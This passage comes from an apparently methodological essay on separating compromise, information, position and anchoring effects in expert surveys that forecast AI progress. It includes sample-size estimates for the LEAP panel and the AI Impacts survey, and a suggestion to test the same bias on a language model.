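|---|---|---|---|
| The set creates the preference | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| The set carries information | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Respondents react to position | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Real results would probably be mixed. Gaps of 20, 8 and 5 points, for example, would suggest that information accounts for 12 of the 20 points, comparison among the scenarios accounts for the other 8, and position has a small separate effect.

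Anchoring could also produce a gap that remains despite the random draw, since reading about rapid progress might raise anyone's expectations. To check for this, another group could read the third scenario in an earlier, unrelated part of the survey. Anchoring should still affect their answers, but a compromise effect should mostly disappear because the scenario is no longer one of the options. A gap that remains despite the draw might also come from a habit of treating options as informative even when they aren't.

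The best correction depends on what causes the preference for the middle option. If the cause is the option's position in the list, averaging over the presentation orders is enough. If people are learning from the scenarios, the survey can ask for their own forecast before showing any. If the set of options creates the preference, there may be no single underlying judgment to recover, and the survey should report the results for both sets.

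A panel the size of LEAP, which has 339 experts, is too small for the full experiment. Each combination of third scenario and source would have about 85 people, and the difference between the first two gaps would have a standard error of about 11 points. Detecting a 20-point difference reliably would take nearly 800 people. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents, enough to detect a difference of about 11 points.

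A researcher could run the same experiment on a language model in an afternoon. It would need many different scenario questions instead of many respondents, because repeating one question to a model mostly measures the same bias again.
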